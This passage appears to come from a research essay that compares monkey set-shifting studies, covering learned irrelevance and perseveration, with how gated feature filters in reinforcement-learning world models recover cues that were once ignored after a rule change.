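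Baxter and Gaffan suggest that the monkeys trained on shape never filtered out colour. They could have learned that a green A and a red A both earned a reward and that a green B and a red B did not, without learning that colour was irrelevant. Such a monkey would be like a world model that keeps red and green separate under rule A even though they are bisimilar. The model stores more than the task requires, but it still has the colour information when the rule changes.

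Fijałkiewicz, Batko and Gruszka (2023), in *Learned Irrelevance, Perseveration, and Cognitive Aging*, distinguish two causes of slow set-shifting. Learned irrelevance is difficulty in using a feature that used to be useless, while perseveration is continued reliance on the feature that used to matter. In a world model, an encoder that has dropped the lamp would cause the first problem, and an outdated policy or old rewards in the replay buffer would cause the second. The monkeys faced both problems at once, so we can't tell from their error counts how much each contributed.

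### What carries over to filtered world models

The gate equations can be applied to the lamp example, although nobody has tested this. Suppose a reward predictor has a gated lamp input with the same settings, and its prediction for the right door has settled at 0.5 under rule B. Its error then has a size of 0.5 on every trial, and its sign depends on the lamp's colour, so the gate starts to open if the lamp's weight exceeds 0.64.

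Löwe and colleagues' networks learn from each trial once and have no replay buffer. With a buffer in which only a tenth of the trials came from after the change, the average push on the gate would be a tenth as strong, and the weight would have to exceed 6.4. Old experience therefore makes it harder to overcome a penalty on readmitting a feature, like the one in Denoised MDPs.

Noise also does more harm in a large model. A gate of 0.05 with a weight of 1.2 shifts the output by only 0.013, which is harmless when there is one ignored input. A thousand such inputs, varying independently, would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4, when the correct answers are +1 and −1. Statistical tests of candidate features avoid this problem because they don't disturb the model's predictions.

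In these networks, the colour always reaches the gate. Noise in a reward predictor or policy can't recover information about a lamp that a frozen encoder has discarded.

The human switch rates don't carry over directly either. Colour only duplicated information that people could already get from position or movement, so they lost little by missing it, especially when position was easy to judge. More people might notice a change like rule B, which lowers their reward. But a reward-based filter could reasonably leave out a duplicate cue, as RePo did with the scoreboard.

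Under rule C, noise in the gate wouldn't make an agent that always chooses the right-hand door try the left one. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* points out that animals keep exploring other options even when the rules are stable, which is a more useful habit here.
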